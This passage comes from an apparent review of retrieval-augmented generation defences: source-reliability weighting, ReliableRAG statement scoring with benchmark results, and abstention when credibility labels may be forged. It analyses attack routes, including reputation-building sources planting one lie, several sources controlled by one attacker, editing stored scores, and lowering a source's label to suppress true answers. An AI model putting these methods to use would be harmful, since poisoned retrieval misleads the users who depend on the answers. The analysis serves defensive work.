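When the rule of Hwang and colleagues is applied to this table, the source it favors depends on how one tie is broken. All sources start with equal weight, so a majority settles every question except the third, which is a three-way tie. If the tie goes to Porbandar, source 2 matches five of the six winning answers and gets a weight of 3 × 5/6 − 1 = 1.5. Source 3 matches four and gets 1, and source 1 matches two and gets 0. In the next round, Hawaii beats Kenya by 1.5 to 1, and source 2 then matches every winning answer. If the tie goes to Mumbai instead, source 3 gets 1.5 and source 2 gets 1, so Maryland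 beats Virginia and source 3 matches every winning answer.

With more sources and the 200 test questions that Hwang and colleagues use, one tie matters less, but several sources run by the same attacker could still raise one another's ratings. An attacker might need only one source. If it answered 199 of 200 questions truthfully and lied about the other, its estimated reliability would be about 0.995, and its lie would carry nearly the greatest possible weight. Each of the researchers' simulated sources gives false information with a fixed probability, such as 90% for a malicious source, so none builds a good record in order to mislead people about one subject.

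### Checking individual statements

*ReliableRAG* compares the documents' content with what a language model learned in training. The model rates each short statement taken from the documents by checking whether the people or things in it exist and whether the claimed relationship between them is true. The claim that Einstein won the first Nobel Prize in Physics gets 0 out of 10, because Einstein and the prize are real but the relationship is false. The system then links the statements with the best combined scores for relevance and credibility into chains that lead to an answer.

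The table gives exact-match results for Llama3-8B on HotpotQA with one false document added per question. Without any defence, the model scored 19.3%. "Ideal" again means a 10 for true documents and a 1 for false ones.

| Method | Ideal scores | Scores from a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Scores in the prompt | 48.4% | 38.5% |
| Discarding low-scored documents | not reported | 38.6% |
| CrAM | 50.8% | 33.4% |
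| *ReliableRAG*, passing on the statements | 53.4% | 40.3% |
| *ReliableRAG*, passing on the source documents | 55.1% | 32.3% |

The version that passes on whole source documents was the best with ideal scores and the worst with scores from a language model, so it depends heavily on good scores. The version that passes on only the statements was still the best with imperfect scores, but it beat discarding documents by less than two points. On the other two sets of questions, it led by 4.2 and 6.5 points.

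The language model was also worse at rating single statements than documents, with an AUC of 0.67 for statements and 0.86 for documents. Part of the gap may exist because the researchers counted true statements in false documents as low-credibility.

If attackers can't edit the stored scores, they need a false statement that the rating model rates as credible. This is probably easiest with recent or obscure facts, which are also the facts people most need retrieval for. Because the system doesn't use information about the source, a medical journal and an anonymous post that make the same claim could get the same score.

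But *ReliableRAG* calculates its scores in advance and stores them, so an attacker might be able to edit them there. It gives relevance a weight of 0.4 and credibility a weight of 0.6. With both on a scale from 0 to 1, a perfectly relevant true statement whose credibility falls from 1 to 0.1 gets 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46. Any statement with full credibility gets at least 0.6, even if it is irrelevant to the question. Checking content when assigning a score therefore doesn't limit the effect of forging it later.

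### Withholding an answer

When labels are doubtful, a model can abstain, which replaces a possible error with no answer. Su and colleagues argue that whether this is safe depends on what happens next. If a system passes doubtful claims to human fact-checkers, its developers may accept abstentions caused by labels and count only reversals as errors. If it publishes its verdicts directly, or if attackers can change its labels, the developers need the strict rule described earlier, which counts these abstentions as errors too.

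The case for abstaining is strongest when a reviewer can check whether the label fits the source. The reviewer might notice that a government page is rated "low" for no good reason, and so discover the forgery. In the main setting, a label swap made the 4B model with standard training withdraw a verdict on roughly 40 of 984 claims, which a review team could probably handle. A forger could still slow the team down by changing labels on many more claims.

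In a system that publishes directly, the same behaviour lets a forger suppress true answers. For example, if a health ministry's page refutes a false claim about a vaccine, a forger who lowers the page's label may change the model's answer from "refutes" to "not enough information", leaving the claim uncorrected. The forger doesn't have to write anything or make the model support the claim.

How much an attacker must control depends on what triggers abstention. If a system abstains only when every relevant source has a low rating, a forger has to lower the ratings of all the good ones. If it abstains whenever documents contradict each other, a single poisoned document is enough to make it abstain, whatever the document's label. Even without an attack, that rule would leave many CONFACT claims unanswered because their sources often conflict.

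A developer could combine abstention with the hidden-label design by getting one verdict with labels and one without. The system would publish the verdict when the two match and send the claim to a reviewer when they differ. Forged labels could then delay an answer but not change it. None of these papers tests this arrangement, but the label-removal results for the 4B model suggest that about one confident verdict in 13 would need review even without an attack. Reviewers would have to check each rating at its original source, because the forger may have changed the copy stored in the system.
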